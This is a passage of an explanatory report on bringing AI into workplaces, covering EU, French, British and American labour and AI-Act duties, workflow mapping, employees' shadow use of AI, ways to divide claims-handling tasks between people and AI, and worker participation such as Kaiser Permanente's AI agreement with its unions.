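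In France, the central right is consultation. Article L. 2312-8 of the Labour Code requires companies with at least 50 employees to consult the works council, the *comité social et économique* (CSE), before introducing new technology. Freshfields reports that in the limited number of AI cases so far, the courts have considered how working conditions change, how many employees the project affects and whether it is long-term. Consultation must begin once the project is definite enough to discuss and before the company takes any step to implement it. The CSE normally has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. The company can go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

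French courts have suspended AI roll-outs that employers started too soon. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended several AI tools that a company had begun to use while still consulting its CSE. The company called this a pilot, but the court treated it as the first stage of the roll-out. A court in Créteil suspended another company's roll-out that July. Freshfields notes that other rulings have excused employers from consulting on experiments that were optional and involved few employees. A compulsory trial across a whole department would probably still require consultation. Obstructing the CSE can also be a criminal offence.

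### Deploying the system

The employer's duties continue after launch. For high-risk systems, most of them are in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the part of the AI Act that applies to deployers from December 2027. The employer will have to:

- follow the supplier's instructions, and monitor how the system works;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
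- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- suspend the system and alert the supplier and the authorities if using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights;
- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

The word "authority" matters most for worker agency. Under this rule, a clerk who can see that a ranking is wrong but needs her manager's permission to change it would be a poor choice of overseer.

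The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, someone significantly harmed by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right is in Article 86, outside the chapter that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which doesn't apply until December 2027. A worker who relied on the right before then would probably face a dispute over whether it covered any system yet.

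Article 26 may not apply to some systems until much later. The Digital Omnibus exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, so an employer could install such a system in 2029 without having to give workers the notice the Act requires. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Suppliers update AI products so often that many will probably lose the exemption sooner, but employers will depend on suppliers to tell them whether an update counts as significant.

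Article 4 of the Act already applies to nearly every employer that uses AI. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July, they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course could probably satisfy this wording even if the clerks still couldn't recognise a wrongly ranked leak.

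### The dispute over notice to workers

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system on them. It doesn't give them a right to be consulted or to refuse. The German employers' federation still wanted the EU to delete the requirement.

BDA's *AI at work* (2026) argues that the notice required by Article 26(7) is redundant because a 2002 EU directive and national labour laws already govern how companies inform and consult employees. It calls the workplace provisions "conceptually alien" to the AI Act. BDA also wanted to delete the AI literacy duty in Article 4, and considered the Commission's proposal to move that duty from employers to governments too timid. The EU kept a weakened literacy duty on employers and left Article 26(7) unchanged.

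The duplication argument is strongest for large German companies, since their works councils will usually learn about an AI system long before Article 26(7) requires it. It is weaker elsewhere because the 2002 directive lets countries exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees or workplaces with fewer than 20, and it works mainly through representatives, which many workers don't have. The Act's *Recital 92*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that workers still need this information where other duties to inform them don't apply. Employers can give the notice through existing national procedures, so a company that already informs its works council properly shouldn't have much extra to do.

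Unions, by contrast, complain that EU protection is too weak and may become weaker. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who directs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears the political climate will weaken the coming EU rules on AI at work. The delay to Article 26 and the softer literacy duty lend her fear some support. Aloisi and De Stefano add that workers have no real influence if they first hear about a system shortly before it is installed. They want unions to bargain over its introduction and design.

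The next dispute is about *algorithmic management*, the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. On 30 November the responsible European Commission vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, still hoped that the Commission would adopt its proposal for a Quality Jobs Act, including a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so employers are unlikely to have new obligations under it for some time. Technology Industries of Finland's *AI at work* argues that a new directive would do more harm than good because existing law already works. It cites the €32 million fine that the French data protection authority imposed on an Amazon subsidiary in 2023 for excessive monitoring. The fine supports the paper's argument on surveillance, but it is little evidence that existing law works when employers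 change a job without monitoring anyone excessively.

Platform workers, such as delivery riders who find work through an app, have more legal rights over automated systems than other workers do. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the deadline for putting the Platform Work Directive into national law was 2 December. The directive gives these workers information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and ways to contest them. The Commission was still urging governments to pass the necessary laws, so platforms should check what each country has done.

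EU law sets a minimum. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), member states can keep or pass laws more favourable to workers and encourage collective agreements that go further.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain has no general statute on AI at work, so employers' duties come from older laws. The letting agency, with thirty staff and no union, has fewer duties than a large company. It must still carry out a data protection impact assessment if the software is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Regulations from 1977 and 1996 also require it to consult the clerks, directly or through representatives, on how new technology will affect their health and safety. This duty applies during planning as well as at launch.

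Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when the relevant provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Employers now have more legal grounds for letting software alone make significant decisions about workers, unless those decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. Employers must tell workers about any significant decision made by software alone and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

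In British companies with at least 50 employees, staff can request a formal arrangement for the employer to inform and consult them, which normally covers substantial changes in how work is organised. The request generally needs support from 2% of employees, and at least 15 people. An employer planning at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must start consulting representatives at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if it plans 100 or more. If an employer recognises a union, its duty to negotiate over AI depends largely on what the recognition agreement covers.

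The National Labor Relations Act requires American employers to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, but only if their workers have a union. Only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to one. The employer doesn't have to reach an agreement, and once negotiations reach a genuine impasse, it can usually impose its last offer. The union therefore has more power than a right to consultation would give it, but not a veto.

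The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether an employer must bargain with a union over the decision to use AI, or only over its effects. In 1964 it held that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with contractors who did the same work. In 1981 it held that a company could end an unprofitable contract without bargaining over the decision, though it still had to bargain over the consequences for employees. Unions can argue that replacing clerks with software is like replacing them with contractors, while employers can reply that they are changing the nature of the business. Bargaining over effects such as layoffs, workload and pay is much less controversial. The National Labor Relations Board has also held since 1997 that employers must bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace.

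An American employer without a union may break the law by copying the letting agency's group. The same Act prohibits companies from dominating or supporting a "labor organization", and the Board has applied that term to staff committees that management set up to discuss working conditions. An employer can ask employees for ideas, but a committee that negotiates with management over their jobs may be illegal if management controls it.

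Several states and cities regulate automated employment decisions directly:

- **Illinois.** Since 1 January 2026, employers must notify workers when they use AI in decisions about hiring, promotion, training, discipline, dismissal or the terms of employment. They must not use AI in ways that have discriminatory effects.
- **California.** Since October 2025, regulations have spelled out how discrimination law applies to automated systems, and employers must keep the related records for four years. From 1 January 2027, separate privacy rules will require larger businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions, including the allocation of work.
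- **New York City.** Since July 2023, employers have needed an independent bias audit before using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion.

California's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a bill to require human review when employers relied on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so employers should keep complying with state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

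Federal law also requires most companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, whether or not AI is the reason.

### One system in three countries

A company that services lifts has 300 technicians in Stuttgart, 200 in Lyon and 150 in Chicago. It wants software that scores technicians on speed and customer ratings and gives the highest scorers the best-paid emergency calls. Stuttgart has a works council, Lyon has a CSE and the Chicago technicians have a union. The company hopes to launch in June 2027.

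| When | Stuttgart | Lyon | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| While it is still choosing a system | Inform and consult the works council (section 90), and pay for an expert | Open consultation with the CSE as soon as the plan is definite enough | Answer the union's requests for relevant information |
| Before it processes technicians' data | Complete a data protection impact assessment | Complete a data protection impact assessment | No general equivalent |
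| Before a pilot | Get the works council's consent to the software and the scoring criteria (sections 87 and 94) | Finish consulting the CSE, unless the pilot is small and optional | Bargain with the union over pay and assignments, to agreement or impasse |
| Before launch | Tell technicians how the scoring works; if this is a change in operations, negotiate over it and agree a social plan (sections 111 and 112) | Tell each technician how the company will evaluate them | Notify technicians that AI affects their terms of work |
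| After launch | Provide human review of significant automated decisions, and support AI literacy | Provide human review of significant automated decisions, and support AI literacy | Check the scores for discriminatory effects |
| From 2 December 2027 | Meet the duties in Article 26, if the system is not exempt | Meet the duties in Article 26, if the system is not exempt | No equivalent federal duty |

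The Stuttgart works council can block the system until the company reaches an agreement with it or wins before the conciliation committee. The Lyon CSE can delay the system, and the Chicago union can make the company negotiate. If Chicago had no union, its technicians would be entitled to little more than a notice and protection from discrimination. The company would be sensible to plan the project around Stuttgart's timetable and share the documents it prepares for Stuttgart with the other two sites, because the Stuttgart council has to see them while the design can still change.

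The scoring makes this system high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. If the company assigned calls only by distance and professional certificates, it would probably avoid that classification. It would still need consent in Stuttgart, because the software would record where each technician went and how long each job took.

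## Mapping the present workflow and dividing it between people and AI

The Stuttgart works council can influence the lift company's scoring software only if someone shows it what technicians do now and what they would do once the software is in use. Most employers have some description of their present work, but it is often wrong on important points. An employer needs an accurate map of the workflow before it hands anything to AI. It can then choose a general approach, divide the tasks between people and AI, and write down the result.

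The example from here on is an insurer's twelve-person team that handles household claims for water damage, such as a landlord's claim for a collapsed ceiling.

### Recording how people do the work now

The insurer's process chart has six boxes: intake, checking the policy, estimating the damage, screening for fraud, paying and refusing. Whoever drew it asked managers how an ordinary claim is handled. The chart doesn't show that one handler phones elderly claimants because they tend to abandon the online form, or that another keeps a private list of builders who inflate their quotes. Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is what the chart shows, from work as done, which includes the phone calls and the private list.

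This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything. People stop noticing what they do every day, and it is awkward to tell the person who wrote a rule about a fix that breaks it. Some of the knowledge is also shared among coworkers rather than held by one person. In the 1980s the anthropologist Julian Orr followed photocopier technicians at Xerox and found that they diagnosed difficult faults largely by telling each other stories about earlier ones, which the manuals didn't cover. An AI agent with only the manuals would probably have known less than a new technician who had spent a few weeks hearing those stories over lunch.

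Bandara and colleagues warn that engineers who lack close contact with a department tend to automate whatever is technically convenient. They also argue that AI now does so much of the programming that the hard part is deciding what to hand over to AI and where people should oversee it. They advise keeping engineers working with the department for as long as the system runs, instead of collecting the department's knowledge once at the start.

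Observing the work reveals much of what the chart omits. Two observers could sit with the handlers for several half-days and follow real claims from beginning to end, including some that went badly, noting every hand-off, delay, correction and departure from the chart. They could then ask each handler what she noticed first in one difficult claim and what a new colleague would have missed. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed this kind of interview with fire commanders, who could describe a particular fire far better than they could explain their expertise in general.

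*Process mining* software can also help by reconstructing the order of steps from the timestamps in a company's systems. It can cover thousands of claims where an observer covers thirty, but it misses steps the systems don't record, such as the phone call to the elderly claimant. It can also easily turn into surveillance of the handlers, so the insurer should look only at totals for the whole team.

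*The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026) examined how 15 designers of digital products weighed up AI at work. The study began with group workshops that used invented scenarios, such as an order from above to adopt AI. All but one of the participants were then interviewed alone, to reach opinions that people may not express in front of others. An employer could use both private interviews and invented scenarios. A scenario lets a handler talk about pressure from managers without accusing her own. The designers cared about skill, responsibility and professional worth as well as efficiency, so the observers should ask which parts of the job people value. A chart of steps and times won't show this.

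The whole team then corrects the draft map, because people behave differently when somebody is watching and two observers will misunderstand some of what they see.

### Asking about shadow use

The map will also be wrong if it omits employees' shadow use of AI. Suppose the map allows twenty minutes for a letter, but one handler writes it in eight because she pastes the claim into a chatbot on her phone. She is then sending customers' data outside the company, and a project meant to save those twelve minutes can't save them because she already has.

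Shadow use seems to be common. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG across 47 countries, more than half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to concealing it. Shadow use also predates AI. Cha and colleagues recall that programmers once resisted the expensive tools their managers had bought and used free ones without permission.

Some employees keep quiet about their use of AI because they fear punishment, but others want to protect an advantage or keep the time they save. ifanr's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of interviews that the AI company Anthropic held at American businesses, describes two such cases. Two partners at a law firm called in an assistant named Mark to discuss his use of AI, and he thought he was about to lose his job. But his letters were better than his colleagues', and the partners wanted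 to know how he wrote his prompts. He preferred not to share his method because it gave him an advantage. At another company, an executive found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs.

An amnesty for rule-breaking would not help with any of this. An employee who expects to lose ten hours of free time, or eventually her job, if she answers honestly has good reason to lie. The employer therefore has to say what it will do with the saved time before it asks how much there is. The insurer could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for past use they report, and not to raise anyone's targets because of what the mapping finds, at least until the team has agreed on how to divide the gains.

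The insurer should set limits on this promise and state them at the start. It can't let customers' data keep flowing into a personal account, and European and British law may require it to report a serious leak to the regulator within 72 hours. But it can use an honest report to fix the process without treating it as evidence against the person who made it.

Somebody outside the handlers' chain of command should ask the questions. In a team of twelve, a manager can guess who said what, so the notes should list tasks and leave out people. Asking "What would get slower tomorrow if we blocked every AI site?" encourages people to list their uses, whereas they are likely to answer "Do you use unauthorised AI?" with a denial. The interviewer should also ask where people have tried AI and given it up, or refuse to use it. Either can be as hard to admit as unauthorised use, since according to ifanr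 five of the companies in Anthropic's study had dismissed employees who firmly resisted AI.

If the list includes a tool that people clearly need, the insurer should supply a safe version within weeks. Otherwise, people will probably report no shadow use in the next survey, making the map less accurate.

### Choosing a route

Even with a good map of its workflow, an employer still has to decide who will lead the change. The most detailed recent evidence is in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which reported in November on 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use the company's AI model, Claude. It described three patterns: top-down automation, bottom-up experimentation and reorganising around AI. Anthropic sells Claude and interviewed its own customers, so failures are probably underrepresented. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, adds that the researchers chose the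 companies for variety and do not present them as typical of the economy.

In *top-down automation*, managers choose a process to automate. One company in ifanr's account introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. The tool worked well enough for some reviewers to finish a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade reviewers to do twice the work and began considering gift cards as an incentive.

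Top-down projects can save a lot of labour in theory, but they threaten the same experts they need to write the instructions, design the workflow and judge the output. One employee said that cooperating would amount to building their own coffin. Faisal also lists job insecurity and fear of surveillance among the drawbacks.

*Bottom-up experimentation* starts with employees who build what they need. A former airport operations manager made software to track vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, used Claude to build a monitor for filtration rates in Python. These employees knew exactly what was wrong with their own work, whereas a project team would have needed weeks to find out. Of about 100 pieces of AI-built software that the researchers could classify, 80% automated something people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets.

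The problems appear later and often affect other people. A large law firm abandoned a home-made recruitment dashboard after working out what it would cost to maintain, because a commercial product cost $30 to $100 a month. Enthusiasts at another company sent the IT team seven-page instructions that Claude had written in seconds but that took far longer to read. Mark's method, however good, did not spread to his colleagues.

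*Reorganising around AI* means changing who does what. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every site each morning and compile a progress report for the client. An AI agent now does this, and he spends the time talking to clients about the problems that matter. Some companies merged product management, design, programming and testing into a single job so one person could follow a product from start to finish.

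Interviewees often rated the uses that involved the most reorganisation as the most valuable. This agrees with McKinsey's finding about high performers and has the same flaw, because the same people judged both the value and the amount of change. Merging jobs can also leave one person with three people's responsibilities and a single salary. The published examples describe what companies gained from merged jobs much better than what it was like to do them.

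Employees seem to have kept little of the gain. Among the uses whose benefits interviewees described, 55% increased output and 19% cut costs, while 7% directly benefited employees. Most of that 7% was relief from tedious work, and only 1% of uses gave people more time off. The 1% may be an underestimate, because employees who spend saved work time on personal activities have good reason not to tell an interviewer. Two-thirds of the companies also said they were hiring less because of AI.

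The insurer could use more than one pattern. It could give handlers a safe place to experiment for two months, use what they build as evidence of what needs to change, and then reorganise the jobs with them. Managers would still have to pay for maintenance and data access. Some companies in the study did this by building shared data stores and secure hosting for software that staff had made.

### Testing each task

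Next the insurer goes through the map and decides what AI may do at each step. A method for this comes from Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a paper that grew out of CIVIC-AI 2026, a workshop on AI agents and the future of work. They propose three tests:

- **Verifiability.** Can a qualified person inspect the output and see whether it is wrong?
- **Reversibility.** Can somebody correct an error before it does serious harm?
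- **Stakes.** What happens if the decision is wrong or late, or if the person affected can't easily contest it?

An employer can delegate more to AI when errors are easy to see and undo, and limited in effect. People should keep more authority over tasks that involve setting goals, interpreting ambiguous evidence or deciding how a result will affect somebody. Dayos, a Singapore company, used nearly the same criteria to sort its IT requests by risk.

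The tests apply to single tasks. Wu and colleagues set six conditions that a whole workflow must meet to count as augmentation.

| Condition | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Durable net value | The gain survives a full count of checking, exceptions, rework and mental strain | The work has only moved to somebody else |
| Meaningful human control | People have the skill, time, information and authority to catch errors, overrule the AI and carry on without it | Approval becomes a ceremony, and people gradually lose the ability to do better |
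| Clear accountability and recovery | Named people own decisions, escalation and fallback procedures | Nobody owns an error, and a rare case or an outage stops the work |
| Deepening learning | People can still build expertise, judgement and knowledge of AI | They miss the experience they need and come to depend on the output |
| Career pathways | People can still enter the occupation and move up | Junior roles disappear and promotion stalls |
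| Job purpose | The job keeps its motivation, meaning and room for choice | AI gets the desirable tasks and people get the rest |

An employer can check the first three at launch and at regular reviews. The last three need repeated observation over months or years, and they can undermine the first three. Eventually, a handler who has never assessed a leak herself will be approving AI's assessments. If she can't tell a good assessment from a bad one, the workflow is no longer under human control, even though the procedure hasn't changed since launch.

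The second condition also depends on who does the job. Wu and colleagues report that among young workers in Singapore, 74% of those with degrees used new technology at work, compared with 38% of those with secondary qualifications. An override button doesn't give a team control if only its confident members would press it.

The six conditions are a checklist that academics, people from industry and officials agreed on in a single day's discussion. Nobody has yet shown that workflows meeting them turn out better, and the only worked example is a plan for using AI in social surveys. Still, the conditions cover things that productivity figures omit. In Singapore, 70.7% of the firms that had adopted AI said it had made workers more productive, but Wu and colleagues point out that the statistics don't fully capture the work of checking and repairing the output.

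### Asking which tasks people want to give up

The three tests leave out what the worker wants. *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a 2025 study by Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford, surveyed 1,500 American workers on that question. Each worker rated tasks from their own job, for a total of 844 tasks across 104 occupations, and 52 AI experts rated what the technology could do.

Both groups used the *Human Agency Scale*, which describes how much a task needs a person:

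1. **H1.** The AI agent does the task alone.
2. **H2.** The agent needs human input at a few key points to do it well.
3. **H3.** The person and the agent work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
4. **H4.** The agent can't complete the task without substantial human input.
5. **H5.** The agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

A higher level isn't necessarily better, since nobody needs to be continuously involved in copying an address. The scale measures involvement, not authority, so a handler who spends all day supplying facts to an agent that makes the decisions could score H5 and still have no agency in the sense that matters here. An employer should therefore record who makes the decisions next to the level.

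Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, even after Shao and colleagues asked them to consider job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable things. Tax preparers, for instance, strongly favoured letting AI schedule appointments. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only about 17% of tasks. The most common preference across occupations was an equal partnership between worker and AI (H3).

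AI could do some tasks that workers wanted to keep, which Shao and colleagues called the red light zone, but could not yet do others that workers would gladly have given up. On nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Technology companies did not seem to be following workers' wishes. When the team matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to tasks, 41% of the matches were in the red light zone or in a zone where both workers' desire for AI to do the task and AI's ability to do it were low.

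A paper at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction reports that tasks workers associate with agency or happiness "may be disproportionately exposed to AI" (quoted in SmarterArticles' *Automating the Joy Out of Work*, 2026). The finding is tentative, and exposure only means that AI could take over a task. But an employer that automates whatever AI can do would have no particular reason to start with the tedious tasks.

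The division looks different when workers choose it themselves. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to give Claude tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring, and one remarked that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work it helped them with. These workers are well paid, work at an AI company and have more freedom than most. Even so, they arrived at something close to the three tests without a committee, and they also considered enjoyment because they were dividing up their own work.

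The capability ratings in Shao's survey are out of date, because experts gave them in early 2025 and newer models can do more. When Anthropic surveyed its engineers that August, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and many said that what they could delegate kept changing. Over the previous six months, the number of actions Anthropic's coding agent took without human input had risen from about 10 to about 20, and planning and design had grown from 1% to 10% of its use. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that, a year later, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked.

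AI can presumably now do some tasks that it couldn't do at the time of the survey, including some that workers wanted to give up and some that they wanted to keep. This makes the workers' answers more useful than they were, because AI's limitations protect fewer and fewer tasks from automation.

Better models also affect the three tests differently. They make fewer errors, but a wrongly refused claim still does just as much damage. Verifiability can get worse because there is more output to check. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce. A handler who can check one estimate well may be unable to check ninety a day, so the insurer should score verifiability at the volume it expects after launch.

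### Writing the target state and the workflow record

The *workflow record* starts with the target state and adds what happens once the work begins, so that somebody can compare the two. Wu and colleagues recommend these fields, here with entries for the claims team:

- **Present process and objective.** The corrected map, and the aim of settling simple claims in three days instead of nine.
- **The agent's tasks and authority.** It may pay approved claims up to £1,000 and may never refuse one.
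- **Review, override and escalation.** Who checks what, who can overrule it, and where a doubtful case goes.
- **Exceptions, fallback and recovery.** What the team does for a claimant who has nowhere to sleep, and how it works if the system is down for a day.
- **Errors and unintended actions.** Every significant mistake, and anything the agent did without permission.
- **Total effort.** Hours of work including checking and repair, which the pilot will have to measure.
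- **Effects on people.** Skills, learning, promotion, satisfaction, and control over the work.

The last field is the most likely to stay empty because no system fills it in automatically. The insurer should assign it to somebody who isn't responsible for the project's savings. Wu and colleagues also recommend checking the record against surveys of employees, since official figures miss unofficial AI use.

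To divide the work, a handler and an engineer at the insurer score each step independently, then debate any differences. The result might look like this, with Human Agency Scale levels in brackets.

| Step | Can a person check it? | Can somebody undo an error? | Stakes | Who does it | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Easily, against the claimant's own message | Yes, usually within days | Low, unless the home is unsafe | AI registers the claim and asks for missing documents (H1); a handler takes urgent cases | Any handler |
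| 2. Checking the policy | Fairly easily, if the AI cites the clause | Yes, until a decision goes out | Medium | AI proposes an answer and a handler confirms it (H2) | The handler on the claim |
| 3. Estimating the damage | With difficulty, because photographs don't show damp inside a wall | Partly, with a second payment | Medium to high | A handler makes an estimate, then compares it with the AI's (H3) | The handler, or a loss adjuster on large claims |
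| 4. Screening for fraud | With difficulty, because many suspicions are never resolved | Partly, but the delay has already hurt an honest claimant | High | AI points out inconsistencies and an investigator decides (H4) | The head of investigations |
| 5. Paying | Easily, against the approved estimate | Partly, since money is hard to recover | Low up to £1,000, higher above it | AI pays small approved claims (H1); a handler releases the rest | Any handler can hold a payment |
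| 6. Refusing a claim | With difficulty, because it turns on how one reads the policy and the evidence | Partly, since many people never appeal | High | A handler decides and writes the reasons; AI only finds documents (H5) | The team leader |

The record itself should contain names and deputies in the last column, because "the team leader" can't overrule anything while she is on holiday.

At step 3 the handler goes first because people who see a number tend to stay close to it. Wu and colleagues likewise advise social survey researchers to do the initial coding of answers themselves, before AI influences them. This order takes longer, so the insurer could reasonably let AI go first on small claims and have the handler go first on the rest. The pilot would help to show whether having the handler go first is worth the extra time.

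Steps 5 and 6 carry different risks, although they look like two outcomes of a single decision and a manager may want to treat them alike. If the AI wrongly pays £600 for a carpet, the insurer loses £600. If it wrongly refuses a claim for a ceiling, a family may live under a tarpaulin for months, and the insurer may never find out about the mistake. An insurer that thinks only of its own losses would probably assign people to the payments rather than the refusals.

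### Checking the whole job

Each row of the table is defensible, but together the rows may still leave handlers with a bad job. AI now registers the claims and pays the small ones, so handlers still deal with refusals but have lost the first conversation with a claimant and much of the pleasure of telling people that their money is on the way. If the same twelve people also handle more claims, a handler who used to spend five hours a week on refusals and disputes might now spend fourteen. The table doesn't show this because it has a column for the stakes to the claimant but none for the effect on a handler's week.

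Researchers have long recognized that automation gives people different work, some of it entirely new, rather than simply less of the old kind. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) traces this idea to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science from the early 1980s, where it is the central claim. Anthropic employees, for example, now spend time building tools to keep track of their agents. The claims handlers will also have new tasks, such as explaining to a claimant why the system asked for the same photograph twice.

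Scoring steps separately can also miss errors that carry over from one step to the next. If AI records the wrong cause of a leak at intake, it will check the policy against that cause at step 2, and a handler who sees only the cited clause will confirm the mistake. The model of AI chains by Demirer and colleagues predicts that firms will want to remove the human checkpoints between neighbouring steps, which would make such errors harder to catch. The insurer should therefore test hand-offs as well as steps, and whoever refuses a claim should check the claimant's original message.

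A *job-level check* addresses the first problem. Before the group approves the target state, the insurer writes out an ordinary week for each role before and after the redesign, with the hours for each task. Handlers then mark which hours need judgement, which involve other people, which teach them something and which they dread. They also state the Human Agency Scale level they want for each task. The group sends the design back if the dreaded hours have tripled or most of the hours that need judgement have gone.

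After the check, the insurer might give the first phone call back to the claims handlers. AI can do intake at H1, but the handlers want H3 because they like the calls and learn things from callers that the form doesn't ask about. The insurer could let AI fill in the form during the conversation, spread the refusals across the team, including the team leader, and accept that it will process somewhat fewer claims. Managers may object, since AI could do intake more cheaply. Whether the extra expense is worth it depends partly on how many handlers would otherwise leave, and managers should compare the two weeks side by side before deciding.

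The table will go out of date, and waiting for the technology to settle won't solve that, so the target state needs a review date. Six months may be too long at first, because Anthropic's coding agent doubled the number of steps it took unaided in about that time. Three months would be safer for the first year, with an earlier review if the supplier changes the model, serious errors appear or the handlers ask for one.

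At each review, the insurer can run the new system on a fixed set of old claims, including the unusual ones observers found during the mapping. It then rescores the six steps and repeats the job-level check. The scores for stakes will rarely change, but those for verifiability might rise or fall a lot. A task can go back to people if they have stopped catching errors in it, or if they miss doing it.

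If frequent reviews each move another task to AI, the handlers will come to dread them and will soon stop volunteering what they know, as the experts in top-down projects did. The insurer can reduce this problem by noting, beside each task that stays with people, why it stays. Tasks that people keep because AI is still bad at them may well move at the next review, but those they keep because somebody should answer to the claimant, or because they make the job worth doing, shouldn't move just because the model has improved.

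## Bringing workers into the decisions

The claims handlers' influence depends on how much power the insurer gives them and when it consults them. By the time they mark the hours they dread, the insurer has already decided to use AI, chosen a supplier and set a goal of settling simple claims in three days. The handlers can still win back the first phone call. But if claims are slow mainly because loss adjusters take a week to visit, it is too late for the handlers to suggest hiring another adjuster instead.

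### Four degrees of participation

Employers use the word "involvement" for at least four different things:

- **Informing.** The insurer tells handlers that AI will estimate damage from photographs. They can prepare for the change but not alter it.
- **Consulting.** The insurer asks for their views on the tool before it decides.
- **Deciding jointly.** The tool goes live only if managers and the handlers' representatives both agree, or if somebody neutral settles the dispute.
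- **Starting projects.** A handler proposes her own use of AI, such as a tool that finds a claimant's earlier letters, and gets time and money to try it.

Management gives workers more power over its plans by consulting them than by only informing them, and still more by deciding jointly with them. Letting workers start their own projects gives them a different kind of freedom, which may not include a say over management's plans. For example, a claims handler who builds an excellent search tool may still have no say over the system that screens claims for fraud.

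The law in some countries sets a minimum level of worker involvement, and employers can usually offer more. The insurer should tell workers beforehand how much say they will have in each decision. If handlers think they are deciding something and then find that managers were only collecting views, they will probably be less helpful next time.

### What workers can still change at each stage

Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI*, drew on more than 50 interviews to describe four stages at which workers can take part. They can help to define the problem, design the tool together with the work around it, plan the training, and arrange fair transitions for people whose jobs change or disappear. At the insurer, the stages might look like this:

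| Stage | What handlers can still change | What is usually settled already |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Whether slow claims call for AI, another loss adjuster or a shorter form | Very little |
| Designing the tool and the work | Which steps AI does, what handlers see on the screen, who can override it | The aim, the budget and often the supplier |
| Training | The paid hours, the teachers, whether people practise on real claims | The tool and the division of tasks |
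| Fair transitions | Notice, retraining, pay protection, the choice of a new post | Which jobs will go |

Many employers first ask workers for their views when an AI tool is nearly ready, to find out whether it works. By then, other people have decided what the tool is for and how the workflow will change.

The employer doesn't have to go through the stages in this order. If the insurer promises early that nobody will lose their job or pay because of the project, handlers can discuss the problem more honestly.

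### How Kaiser Permanente and its unions negotiated

Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit American healthcare provider and insurer with more than 240,000 employees, has gone further than most employers in trying to involve workers at all four stages. In 2025 it reached an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its nurses, technicians and other staff.

Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. They had unusual access but were not entirely detached. Thomas Kochan, an emeritus professor at MIT, had presented the four-stage framework to both sides before the talks began. The researchers sat in on some of the unions' private meetings but none of management's, and both sides could comment on a draft of the report.

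Kaiser was better prepared for such talks than almost any other American employer. After a period of strikes and intense competition, it formed a partnership with its unions in 1997. One of their early agreements, still in force, protects workers from layoffs when technology changes their jobs. In 2005 they created *unit-based teams*, in which a department's frontline workers and managers, often with a doctor or dentist, meet regularly to improve how they work. Kaiser now has more than 3,500 such teams.

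The AI talks ran from May to August 2025. Seventeen union representatives and seventeen managers met six times, for two or three days each, and spent more than 150 hours on the subject. They used *interest-based bargaining*, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone argues over terms. Two people who want the same orange, for example, can share it if they learn that one needs the juice and the other the peel.

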